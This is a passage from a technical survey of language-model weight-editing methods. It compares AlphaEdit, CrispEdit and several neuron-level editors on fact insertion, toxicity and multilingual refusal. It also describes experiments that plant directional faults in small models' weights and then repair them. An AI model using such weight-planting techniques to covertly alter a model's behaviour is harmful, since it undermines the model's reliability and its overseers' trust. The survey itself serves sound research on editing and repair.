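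Much of the text that the edited models generated was incoherent. A fault in the text-generation code seemed to be partly responsible, and replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to their published scores. The edited models still generated incoherent text, however, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or the software was the remaining cause. An efficacy of 99% in a two-answer comparison therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is usable.

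Among the newer models tested, the method worked best on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and a fall in locality from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Llama-3.2-3B, efficacy was 97.5%, but locality fell from 87.1% to 66.5%. On Gemma-2-2B, only 45.3% of the edits succeeded.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the method fails on Gemma-2 because the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the update doesn't have the effect the formula assumes. They didn't test this explanation. The method also failed on Phi-3, at 48.9%, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored 46.4%, which is close to chance, while the other unedited models scored between 8% and 22%. The problem may therefore be in how the test reads Phi-3's probabilities.

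The results for longer editing runs are harder to interpret.

| Efficacy on CounterFact (%) | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models were at chance level. Suresh and Hariharan take this as a limit on how much the projection can protect, and suggest that the available directions fill up. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits doesn't fit that account. Its score there appears to cover all 10,000 facts, so if it had lost half of the first 5,000 comparisons, it would have had to regain nearly all of those while learning 5,000 more facts. Its scores on general tests also declined only gradually. A fault in the run or the evaluation at 5,000 edits seems more likely, and it could have affected the other models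 too. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

The evidence of damage to Llama-3-8B is better, because several tests show it. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a short passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. That decline began after about 5,000 edits, beyond the range of the original experiments.

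### Why AlphaEdit's scores differ between papers

The published results for AlphaEdit on CounterFact look contradictory even for versions of one model, Llama-3-8B.

| Study | Edits (batch size) | What counts as a successful edit | Efficacy | Locality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1,000 (100) | The model writes the new answer | 97.3 | 31.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 975 (100) | The new answer is more probable than the old | 99.8 | 73.3 |
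| *AlphaEdit* | 2,000 (100) | The new answer is more probable than the old | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 (100) | The new answer is more probable than the old | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| Ikram and colleagues | 3,000 | Another model accepts the written answer | 74.9 | Not tested |
| *BetaEdit* | 5,000 (1) | The new answer is the top prediction | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Scoring probably explains most of the gap in locality between the first two rows, which have nearly the same number of edits and the same batch size. Park and colleagues require the model to produce the correct neighbouring answer itself, while Yang and colleagues only require it to be more probable than the inserted one. (Yang and colleagues also used the version of Llama-3 that its developer trained to follow instructions.)

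The zero in the last row is mainly due to the long run of single edits. After 300 edits under the same rule, efficacy was 97.3%. Choosing between two answers at random would score 50%, so the Llama-3 results in *BetaEdit* and the reproduction study are closer than they look.

The two results for GPT-J at 5,000 edits disagree, with 95.9% efficacy in one and 48.3% in the other. Scoring can't explain the gap, because the lower figure comes from the more lenient rule. Batch size probably doesn't explain it either, because the lower figure also comes from larger batches, which usually do less harm.

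AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also varies. In the original experiments, MEMIT had an efficacy of 65.7% on Llama-3 after 2,000 edits. In *BetaEdit*, MEMIT with the K_p term, which protects earlier edits, reached 87.1% after 5,000 edits under a stricter rule. Part of AlphaEdit's original lead may therefore have come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the projection.

Findings on general ability also conflict. Suresh and Hariharan found little loss up to 3,000 edits, while Ikram and colleagues found that 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit cut MMLU accuracy from 69.5% to 47.4%. The studies used different versions of Llama-3 and scored MMLU differently, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

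### Protecting the loss with CrispEdit

CrispEdit, a method by Ikram and colleagues, minimises the error on the new facts while allowing the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text to change by only a small amount. Keeping every output of a matrix the same is stricter than necessary, because many changes to those outputs hardly affect the model's predictions.

For a small weight change δ, written as one long vector, the loss changes by about

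½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Directions with large eigenvalues have high curvature, and along those with eigenvalues near zero the loss is almost flat. CrispEdit confines its updates to the flat directions.

The formula holds only if training has brought the loss to a minimum, which is rarely true of large models. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss. The loss then no longer has to be at a minimum, and a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, replaces H.

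Either matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, making it far too large to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with two much smaller matrices for each layer: the average of aaᵀ over the input vectors a, and the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g with respect to the layer's outputs. The curvature for each pair of input and output directions is then approximately the product of two eigenvalues, one from each matrix. Merullo and colleagues use this approximation in their method for removing memorised text.

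That method deleted the low-curvature parts of a matrix, whereas CrispEdit writes new facts into them. In the earlier example with products of 12, 4, 3 and 1, covering 60% of the total requires blocking only the first combination, u₁ with v₁. A projector like AlphaEdit's depends only on inputs, so protecting v₁ would also block u₂ with v₁, even though the loss is much less sensitive to that change.

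CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts by gradient descent. At each step it expresses the gradient Q in these directions, sets the blocked entries to zero and converts the result back:

Q′ = U_out((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ∘ M)U_inᵀ

The columns of U_in and U_out are the input and output directions, M contains a one for each allowed combination and a zero for each blocked one, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry.

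Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, any update that leaves all the sampled outputs unchanged also lies in the flat directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix. CrispEdit can therefore use every update that an exact version of AlphaEdit could, and others. The researchers tested K-FAC, an approximation of this matrix, on a small image classifier that learned to recognise digits and then clothing. K-FAC preserved digit recognition nearly as well as the exact curvature, while projecting away from common inputs gave a worse trade-off.

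The main comparison, which includes the zsRE results above, used 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of three datasets. The efficacy scores are for prompts with and without an introduction to the question. CrispEdit made all the edits at once, while CrispEdit-Seq made them 100 at a time.

| Edits and method | Efficacy, with / without introduction | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Mean of the five tests |
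|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| zsRE: AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| zsRE: CrispEdit | 80.5 / 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| zsRE: CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 / 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| CounterFact: AlphaEdit | 74.9 / 50.5 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
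| CounterFact: CrispEdit | 79.4 / 38.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 63.4 |
| CounterFact: CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 / 39.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 |
| WikiBigEdit: AlphaEdit | 72.9 / 73.9 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| WikiBigEdit: CrispEdit | 77.0 / 28.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| WikiBigEdit: CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 / 40.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 62.9 |

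Projection clearly helps preserve existing abilities. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same zsRE edits, the model scored 45.0 on IFEval and 50.0 on GSM8K. CrispEdit, which projects the update, kept these abilities nearly intact, even when Ikram and colleagues estimated the curvature from only 100 text samples.

Averaged over all three datasets, CrispEdit's mean falls by about 0.4 points, or 0.7% of its original value, which is consistent with the claim of less than 1% average loss. For CounterFact alone, the mean falls by 1.3%. CrispEdit-Seq loses 1.3 points on WikiBigEdit, or about 2%.

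The average hides the falls of 3 to 4 points in ARC-Challenge mentioned earlier, and with CrispEdit-Seq that score falls by 4 to 6. Ikram and colleagues used 200 examples per task, so a fall of 3 points is a net loss of six answers. The standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points, so no single drop is convincing. All six scores fell, but they share one baseline and probably the same questions, so they aren't independent evidence of harm. All 36 edited models in the full comparison, whatever the method, also scored below the unedited model's 58.0. Either editing commonly harms this ability, or the unedited model's score was high by chance on these questions. The sample is too small to tell which, or to establish that the loss on any one of these tests is below 1%.

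CrispEdit's lead in efficacy depends on the prompt. Without the introduction, AlphaEdit succeeded more often on both CounterFact (50.5% against 38.4%) and WikiBigEdit (73.9% against 28.4%), so CrispEdit's better retention came with fewer successful edits. The zsRE results are clearer evidence of better retention, because CrispEdit-Seq was at least as successful as AlphaEdit with both prompts and its mean score on the five tests was 17 points higher.

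None of the five tests specifically measures recall of rare facts, which declined most when Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature components. CrispEdit changes those same components, and a curvature estimate averaged over Wikipedia text gives little weight to facts that the text seldom uses. GSM8K showed no loss of arithmetic, but it is still untested whether the model can recall obscure names and dates after 3,000 such edits.

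## How do row-level edits choose and change their rows?

AlphaEdit and CrispEdit limit the directions of an update but let it change every weight in a matrix. A row-level edit instead limits which weights can change, usually to those of chosen neurons or attention heads (both called units below). Its designer has to choose which units to edit and how to change their weights.

### Projection with a mask

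The simplest row-level edit adds a mask to the formula for removing a direction:

W′ = W − αddᵀWM

As before, α is the strength of the edit, and M is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the columns to edit.

In the earlier four-column example, the neurons write 5, 0, 2.2 and 0.4 along d for each unit of activation. Removing d from every column makes a total squared weight change of 30. Editing only the first column makes 25/30, or 83%, of that change. Editing the third column as well raises this to 99.5%, while the other two neurons keep their original weights.

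The masked edit gives a weaker guarantee than the whole-matrix edit, because the output can still have a component along d. After the two-column edit, the fourth neuron still writes 0.4 along d for each unit of activation.

### Ranking by weights or by contributions

Suppose the four neurons have average activations of 0.1, 1, 1 and 10.

| Neuron | Weight along d | Average activation | Contribution along d | Cosine of column with d |
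|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

Ranking neurons by their weights can miss the ones that contribute most to the layer's output along d. An editor who picks two neurons by their weights chooses 1 and 3. That edit makes 99.5% of the full weight change but removes only 2.7 of the 6.7 that the layer writes along d. Picking by contribution selects neurons 4 and 3, and editing them removes 6.2 of the 6.7 with only 17% of the full weight change.

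SWEET, the method that Fu and colleagues use against distracting details in maths problems, ranks units by contribution. The score of neuron j is the average of

a_j(dᵀw_j)

over the tokens of several reasoning texts, where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j its column of outgoing weights. For an attention head, the head's output vector takes the place of a_j w_j. An average can still miss an influential neuron. If a neuron writes +3 along d on half of the tokens and −3 on the rest, it scores zero and SWEET doesn't edit it.

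Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, rank units by a cosine instead:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where v is the direction to strengthen, W holds the unit's outgoing weights and μ is its average input. Dividing by the length of the output stops layers with large outputs from dominating the ranking. For a single neuron, however, Wμ is just its column multiplied by its average activation, so the size of the activation cancels out and only its sign matters. Neuron 4 would get the same score with an average activation of 0.1 as with 10. This doesn't apply to attention heads, because a head's input is a vector and its direction affects the direction of the output.

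The two methods also estimate their directions differently. Fu and colleagues collect up to 20 problems that a model solves in their original form but gets wrong once an irrelevant condition is added. To find the direction for neurons, they run the model on the same reasoning text after each version of the problem and average the differences in the residual stream, using only the positions where the model's predictions differ most. For heads, they compare averages over the whole answers that the model wrote for each version. In both cases they give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot between problems. Sun and colleagues sort a model's answers by whether they show the desired behaviour, then take the difference between the two groups in the average output of each attention or MLP block.

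### Ranking neurons for a fact

To correct a fact, an editor can use the direction associated with its answer. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and its row for "Tokyo", here called u, is the direction that raises the score of "Tokyo". Pan and colleagues use these directions in FiNE. They give the model a prompt such as "The next host city of the Olympic Games is" and calculate, for each neuron,

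c = a(u · w)

where a is the activation at the prompt's last token and w the outgoing weights. This is the same product as in SWEET, with u in place of d and a single prompt instead of an average.

FiNE ranks neurons from all but the last few layers together, takes the top k for each token of the old answer, and combines the sets. It excludes the last few layers because changing them may make the model less fluent. FiNE's prompt contains the relation as well as the subject, unlike ROME's key, so another question about the same subject, such as how often the Games take place, can lead to different neurons.

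However, the score is calculated as if each neuron's output went straight to the unembedding matrix, so it leaves out the effects of later layers. This omission should matter least in the final layers, which FiNE excludes.

NMKE (Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing), which Liu and colleagues propose in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, uses a similar shortcut but measures probability. It adds an extra multiple λ of the neuron's contribution to the stream x and calculates the gain

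log p(y | x + λaw) − log p(y | x)

for the target token y. (The paper then equates this with a difference between two probabilities, which leaves out the logarithms.) Probability depends on how y compares with the other tokens. A neuron that raises the scores of all tokens equally can rank highly in FiNE, but its gain in NMKE is zero.

NMKE scores each neuron on a batch of prompts and selects those that rank highly on either the number of prompts with a positive score or the highest score on any one prompt. With three prompts, a neuron scoring 0.1 on each would rank highly on the first measure, and one scoring −0.1, −0.1 and 2 would rank highly on the second. Liu and colleagues call the first type knowledge-general neurons and the second type knowledge-specific neurons.

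Switching off ten general neurons was enough to make LLaMA2-7B produce brackets and corrupted symbols. A small change to a neuron's outgoing weights is much milder than switching it off, but general neurons contribute to so many prompts that any error in their new weights can affect many of the model's outputs.

### How many units to edit

FiNE takes a fixed number of neurons for each token of the answer, which comes to about 20 per fact. In NMKE the fraction varies with how evenly the scores are spread, measured by the normalised entropy

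H = −(1/ln n) Σ p_i ln p_i

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and p_i is neuron i's share of the total after rescaling. Four neurons with equal shares give H = 1, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.12. NMKE multiplies H by one constant and adds another to get the fraction of neurons to select, so it edits more of them when the scores are more even. It does this separately for general and specific neurons.

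NMKE counts general neurons indirectly, by calculating the entropy of neurons' scores within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. A high average shows that many neurons had similar scores on each prompt, but they may have been different neurons from one prompt to the next.

Steer2Edit sets the number of units and the strength of each edit together. It chooses the strengths λ_i that maximise

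Σ g_i λ_i − ρ(η Σ|λ_i| + ((1 − η)/2) Σ λ_i²)

where ρ controls the overall size of the edit and η controls how many strengths are exactly zero. (The paper calls η α, a letter already in use here.) The solution is

λ_i = sign(g_i) max(|g_i| − ρη, 0) / (ρ(1 − η))

so any unit whose cosine is between −ρη and ρη stays as it was. When Fu and colleagues adapted Steer2Edit to their maths problems, the best of 18 settings had ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, which puts the cut-off at 0.05. If columns pointed in random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers, only about one in 700 would pass it.

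The number of edited units also depends on the behaviour. In Sun and colleagues' best settings, edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while edits to shorten a model's reasoning changed many neurons across many layers.

SWEET considers only units with a positive average contribution. Fu and colleagues tested editing different fractions of these units on 100 problems, with and without distractions, and chose the fractions that came closest on average to each model's best accuracy. For neurons, this was the top 25%. For heads, editing the top 25% and editing all of them tied, and they chose all. In Qwen3-4B, that is 824 heads, or about 70% of the model's total. This edit is not sparse, but it counts as row-level because it leaves the remaining heads unchanged.

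### Changing what the units write

SWEET applies the masked projection with α = 1, so the selected units no longer write along d. Because it selects only units with positive scores, it can change the output along d more than a whole-matrix edit would. If three heads contribute +5, +2 and −3 along d, removing d from the whole matrix reduces the total from 4 to 0. Removing d only from the two positive heads leaves −3, so the edited layer writes in the opposite direction.

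Sun and colleagues present Steer2Edit as adding something to each unit's weights:

W′ = W + λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the direction v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1. They choose k̂ so that the added output is largest on the inputs for which the unit already contributes most along v. Substituting k̂ into the formula gives

W′ = W + (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW

This is a projection with a separate strength for each unit, α = −λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖. A negative α increases the unit's contribution along the direction instead of removing it, and an α above 1 reverses it. Steer2Edit can therefore strengthen units that support a behaviour and weaken those that oppose it.

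To compare the two methods, suppose we want less output along d, so Steer2Edit's v is −d. In the table, we set ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.1 for Steer2Edit and apply SWEET's rule to the two neurons with the largest contributions.

| Neuron | Weight along d before | After SWEET's projection | After Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.22 |

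With the earlier activations, SWEET's projection reduces the layer's component along d from 6.7 to 0.5, while Steer2Edit reduces it to about 3.2. Steer2Edit's largest weight change is to neuron 1, which is rarely active.

The size of Steer2Edit's change to a neuron depends on the angle of the neuron's column, not its length. A column half as long as neuron 3's and pointing the same way would have the same cosine, so it would also lose 1.52 along d. But its component along d would be only 1.1 before the edit, so afterward it would write 0.42 in the opposite direction.

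Pan and colleagues don't use a projection in FiNE. They learn a new vector z for each selected neuron by gradient descent and add it to the neuron's outgoing weights. The quantity they minimise is

−log p(new answer | prompt) + α·KL + β·repetition penalty

The KL term keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the original ones. The repetition penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model repeats the new answer immediately after writing it. Without this term, the model might answer "Los Angeles Los Angeles".

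A learned vector z can point in any direction, so FiNE can turn neurons that promoted "Tokyo" into neurons that promote "Los Angeles". The edited model also adds these vectors, in proportion to the activations, on every other prompt that activates those neurons. Whether FiNE preserves other knowledge therefore depends on how specific the chosen neurons are to the edited fact.

### Changing when neurons are active

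In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) change a neuron's incoming weights, whereas the edits above change its outgoing weights. To make a model less toxic, they train a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's averaged residual stream to distinguish toxic from harmless text with about 90% accuracy. The probe's weights for the toxic class form a vector p that points towards toxicity.

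The method then compares p with the rows of W_gate, one of the two input matrices in a gated MLP. LLaMA2-7B has 352,256 of these rows across its 32 layers. The method adds a multiple of p to each of the 16,384 rows that point most nearly opposite to p. This changes 67 million weights, or about 1% of the model.

Suppose p = (1, 0) and a selected row is (−1, 2). On a toxic input of (2, 0.5), the row gives −2 + 1 = −1, so the neuron is almost inactive. Adding p changes the row to (0, 2), which gives 1 for the same input and makes the neuron active. A harmless input of (0, 0.5) gives 1 before and after the edit because it is at right angles to p. Wang and colleagues found that average inputs from maths problems and other general tasks are almost at right angles to their probes, which would explain why the edit has little effect on them.

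The aim is to steer the output away from toxicity by activating neurons that are normally inactive during toxic text. But the method never checks the selected neurons' output vectors. The other input matrix also affects the sign of a neuron's activation, so switching on the gate can either add the neuron's output vector or subtract it. Only experiments can show whether the edit works as intended. The table gives toxicity scores on two tests, where lower is better.

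| Edit to LLaMA2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 |
| Add the probe to the selected rows | 5.2 | 39.9 |
| Add the probe to random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Add a random vector to the selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Subtract the probe from the rows most similar to it | 34.8 | 79.9 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, adding the probe's direction to random rows removes more than two-thirds of the toxicity, so the direction accounts for most of the effect. On ToxiGen, editing random rows this way removes little toxicity, so the choice of rows matters much more.

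The choice of matrix also matters. When Wang and colleagues edited other matrices instead of the gate, the RealToxicityPrompts score was 26.0 for the MLP's output matrix, 38.3 for its other input matrix, and between 30.0 and 52.5 for matrices in the attention blocks. These results support editing the gate for this purpose, but they don't show that incoming weights are a better target in general, because each kind of weight may need its own way of selecting and changing rows.

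### Sparse updates that still reach many neurons

An edit can change few weights without being row-level. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their earlier paper, describes RECT, which starts with an ordinary update and keeps only the individual entries that change most relative to the original weights. A weight that goes from 0.01 to 0.015 changes by 50%, so it ranks above one that goes from 1.0 to 1.1, a change of 10%, even though the second change is 20 times as large in absolute terms.

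Suppose an edit changes 1% of the entries in an output matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. If the changes are scattered evenly, every neuron has about 41 altered outgoing weights, so any active neuron can change the matrix's output. If the same number of changes fills whole columns, only 110 neurons are affected, and the other 10,898 contribute the same output as before for the same activations.

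Training can also produce sparse updates. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning, learns an update as the product BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The product normally changes every weight, and it can do so even when B and A are sparse. For example, if A has one full row, B has the matching full column, and all their other entries are zero, BA still changes every weight.

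*RoseLoRA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by limiting the number of non-zero entries in every row of A and every column of B. During training, it scores each entry by the size of the entry times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if that entry were zero. It gradually sets the lowest-scoring entries to zero until only a fraction τ remains in each row of A and column of B.

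One column of B times one row of A then fills a fraction τ² of the matrix, so r such pairs fill at most rτ², which is equivalent to the bound the paper proves. With τ = 10% and r = 4, the update changes at most 4% of the weights. But each row of A can select a different 10% of the columns, so the changed weights may belong to up to 40% of the neurons. The "row and column-wise" sparsity in the paper's title refers to pruning within the rows of A and columns of B, and doesn't limit the update to a few rows or columns of the model's matrix.

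### Combining neuron selection with null-space protection

Editors can change only a few neurons and also protect existing knowledge by limiting the update's effect on sampled inputs. These two restrictions can conflict if an editor applies one after the other.

NMKE follows AlphaEdit's procedure, then masks the update matrix so that only the selected neurons change. Suppose the key whose output should be preserved is (1, 1) and the projected update is (1, −1). The update leaves that output unchanged because the contributions of its two columns cancel (1 − 1 = 0). If the mask zeroes the second column, the update becomes (1, 0) and shifts the output by 1. Masking a finished update can also weaken the intended change. To avoid both problems, an editor can choose the neurons first and then solve for an update that uses only their columns.

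Selecting rows doesn't cause this conflict. Each row of an update affects only one output coordinate, so if the whole update leaves the output for a kept input unchanged, each row does too. An editor can therefore drop any of the rows without losing the protection.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) try to make models refuse harmful requests in languages such as Bengali as reliably as they do in English. Amplifying the neurons linked to safety in English helped some languages more than others. Liang and colleagues say this is because harmful requests in languages with little training data often activate different neurons.

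They select MLP neurons whose activations differ strongly and consistently between harmful and harmless requests, and edit only the incoming weights of those neurons. (These are columns in the paper's layout and rows in the one used here.) With W_S as the selected rows, the method chooses the update ΔW_S that minimises

‖ΔW_S X_h − D‖² + γ‖ΔW_S X_b‖² + λ‖ΔW_S‖²

while keeping its rank at or below a limit r. The columns of X_h are inputs from harmful requests in the target languages, and those of X_b are inputs from harmless requests. D = Y − W_S X_h is the gap between the current outputs and Y, the activations that similar requests produce in English. This is an approximation, since Y is measured after the MLP's non-linear function and W_S X_h before it.

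Without the limit on rank, the solution is

ΔW_S = DX_hᵀ(X_hX_hᵀ + γX_bX_bᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This has the same structure as MEMIT's update, with harmful requests in place of the new facts and harmless ones in place of the knowledge to keep. To meet the limit on rank, Liang and colleagues rescale the solution to account for the inputs, keep its r largest singular values and undo the rescaling. The calculation needs no gradient descent.

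The middle term of the objective is a penalty, not an exact null-space projection, although the paper uses both descriptions. The edit can therefore still slightly change the selected neurons' outputs on harmless requests. A larger γ reduces this change but also weakens the correction for harmful requests.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer fell from 28.3% to between 14.9% and 17.5% with rank limits from 4 to 512. Selecting the neurons with a trained probe instead gave 14.9%. The precise ranking of neurons may therefore matter less here than in Model Surgery's ToxiGen results, although Liang and colleagues compared two deliberate selection methods and didn't test a random set.

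## Do row-level edits preserve more in direct comparisons?

Row-level edits often, but not always, preserve more than whole-matrix edits when researchers run both on the same model. For factual edits that succeeded about equally often, confining the update to selected neurons raised locality by 11 to 19 points. For direction removal, editing 64 columns instead of all of them changed accuracy by at most about four points in four small models. In a fifth model, it failed on one of three faults.

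A comparison isolates sparsity only if the two edits differ in nothing except the rows or columns they change. Few comparisons come close.

| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| One direction removed from 64 columns or from all columns | Nothing, by design |
| The same edit to more or fewer attention heads | Nothing, by design |
| NMKE and AlphaEdit | The mask also makes each update smaller |
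| FiNE and ROME or MEMIT | The layers, the source of the key, the objective and the form of the update |

### Removing a direction from 64 columns or from all of them

The cleanest comparison comes from Bolla and colleagues, who planted known faults in five models with 70 to 500 million parameters. They did this by adding multiples of one direction to 64 columns in each of two MLP output matrices. The direction favoured words of hesitation over the answers to the test questions.

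They estimated the direction without the original weights by subtracting the MLP's average output over the preceding text from its output at the position where the answer belongs. They then removed the direction from either the 64 columns with the largest components along it or every column in the same two layers.

Each test question has a one-word answer, such as "hot" or "cold", and follows four worked examples. There are 64 questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over three planted faults. (BERT and PubMedBERT fill in a missing word, while the other three models generate text.)

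| Model | Before damage | Damaged | 64 columns edited | All columns edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (135M) | 75.0 | 2.1 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Pythia (70M) | 70.3 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 76.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 75.5 |
| BERT (110M) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| PubMedBERT (110M) | 71.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

On SmolLM2, the two edits differ by one answer out of 192. On Pythia they differ by eight answers, and the all-column result had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across faults.

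The large gap on Qwen2.5 comes from a single fault. With the 64-column edit, the model answered 6 of the 64 questions correctly after that fault and 50 and 48 after the other two, which is why the standard deviation is 38.8 points. Removing the same estimated direction from all columns worked, so the sparse edit probably failed because it changed the wrong columns. The paper is inconsistent about whether complete records exist for this comparison, so the result needs some caution.

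Bolla and colleagues also tested two more faults per model. Averaged over all five faults, the two edits scored the same on SmolLM2, BERT and PubMedBERT. The sparse edit still scored higher on Pythia (65.3% against 61.9%) and lower on Qwen2.5 (62.5% against 75.6%).

The damage barely affected the two BERT models' results on this test, but it lowered their accuracy on a second test with different wording. BERT's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 13.0%, and the sparse edit raised it to 44.8% and the dense edit to 45.3%. PubMedBERT's fell from 64.1% to 45.3%, and each edit raised it to 54.7%.

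### Distance from the original weights

A repaired model can answer correctly even though its weights differ from the originals. Bolla and colleagues measure this difference with the weight restoration error,

E = √(Σ‖W_e − W₀‖² / Σ‖D‖²)

where W₀ is an original matrix, W_e is the same matrix after the repair, D is the damage added to it, and the sums run over the affected layers. Exact restoration gives 0, and leaving the damage alone gives 1.

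Suppose a matrix has the columns (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the damage adds (3, 0) to the first column. The table shows the effect of removing the horizontal direction from different columns.

| Columns edited | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) and (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| The first | (0, 2) and (2, 1) | 0.33 |
| Both | (0, 2) and (0, 1) | 0.75 |
| The second | (4, 2) and (0, 1) | 1.20 |

A sparse edit is the most accurate option if it targets the damaged column, but it is worse than no edit if it targets the wrong one. Editing all columns is safer when the editor doesn't know where the damage is, though it partly degrades the undamaged column.

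The measured errors fit this pattern.

| Model | 64 columns edited | All columns edited |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.068 | 0.128 |
| Pythia | 0.073 | 0.226 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| BERT | 0.351 | 0.216 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.336 | 0.278 |

On SmolLM2 and Pythia, the sparse edit ended much closer to the original weights. On the two BERT models, the dense edit was closer, perhaps because the 64 selected columns missed some of the damaged ones. The two edits tied on Qwen2.5, but the sparse edit's average there includes the failed repair, which had an error of 0.386. Its error on the other two faults averaged about 0.065.

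A smaller change to the weights doesn't necessarily mean more retained knowledge. SmolLM2's weights were nearly twice as far from the originals after the dense edit as after the row-level edit, yet its accuracy was almost the same.

Bolla and colleagues measured retention more directly, using KL divergence on 50 factual prompts and prediction loss on 32 technical sentences, but they report neither for the all-column edit. The closest figures to the 64-column edit are for column-limited repairs with settings chosen by an external language model. KL divergence after those repairs was 0.007 on SmolLM2, 0.006 on Qwen2.5 and 0.112 on Pythia. Perplexity barely changed on the first two and rose from 194.3 to 201.7 on Pythia. Without the same measurements for the all-column edit, we can't tell which version preserved more of what the models knew.

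The set-up also favours the sparse edit, because the fault and the repair both cover 64 columns. When Bolla and colleagues spread one fault over 256 columns, the 64-column repair left SmolLM2 with 15.6% accuracy and Pythia and Qwen2.5 with zero. The same repair reduced PubMedBERT's accuracy from 59.4% to 18.8%. A search that could choose more columns or layers reached 73.4% on SmolLM2 and 78.1% on Qwen2.5, but still zero on Pythia. There are no all-column results for these wider faults to compare with.

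Faults that arise in training may not lie along a single direction. In another experiment, Bolla and colleagues damaged models by training them on unrelated text, with too high a learning rate or with wrong labels. Repairs based on projection and rescaling changed the average score by at most 0.6 points.

### Editing more or fewer units in maths models

SWEET, which suppresses reliance on distracting details, preserved average accuracy on ordinary maths problems. Fu and colleagues tested it on five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of maths problems. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on problems with an added irrelevant statement and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the original problems.

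The average does not show that one model, Qwen3-4B, got worse. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 76.7% to 74.0%, almost entirely because it solved 36 of 90 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, down from 49. Every benchmark was mathematical, so the results provide no evidence about factual recall, languages or other skills.

These figures compare SWEET with the unedited model, not with a whole-matrix edit. The appendix is more useful because Fu and colleagues varied the share of edited units while keeping the directions and rankings fixed. They edited neurons and heads in separate runs, each on 100 problems. The table averages the results over the five models.

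| Share of positively contributing units edited | Neurons: original problems | Neurons: distracting details | Heads: original problems | Heads: distracting details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.0 | 73.6 | 85.2 | 67.0 |
| 5% | 85.8 | 79.0 | 85.8 | 71.8 |
| 25% | 83.8 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| 100% | 82.0 | 81.6 | 86.6 | 76.4 |

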